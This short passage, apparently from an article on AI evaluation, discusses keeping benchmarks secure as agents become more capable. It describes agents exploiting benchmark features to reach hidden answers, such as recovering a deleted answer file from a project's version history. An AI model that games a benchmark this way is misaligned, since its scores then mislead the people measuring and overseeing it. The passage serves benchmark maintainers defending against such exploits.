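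Developers also have to keep checking for new gaps. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that features that were harmless when a benchmark was built may become exploitable as agents improve. It also points out that blocking one route to hidden information doesn't necessarily make the information unavailable. Deleting a file of answers, for example, doesn't help if the agent can recover them from the project's version history.
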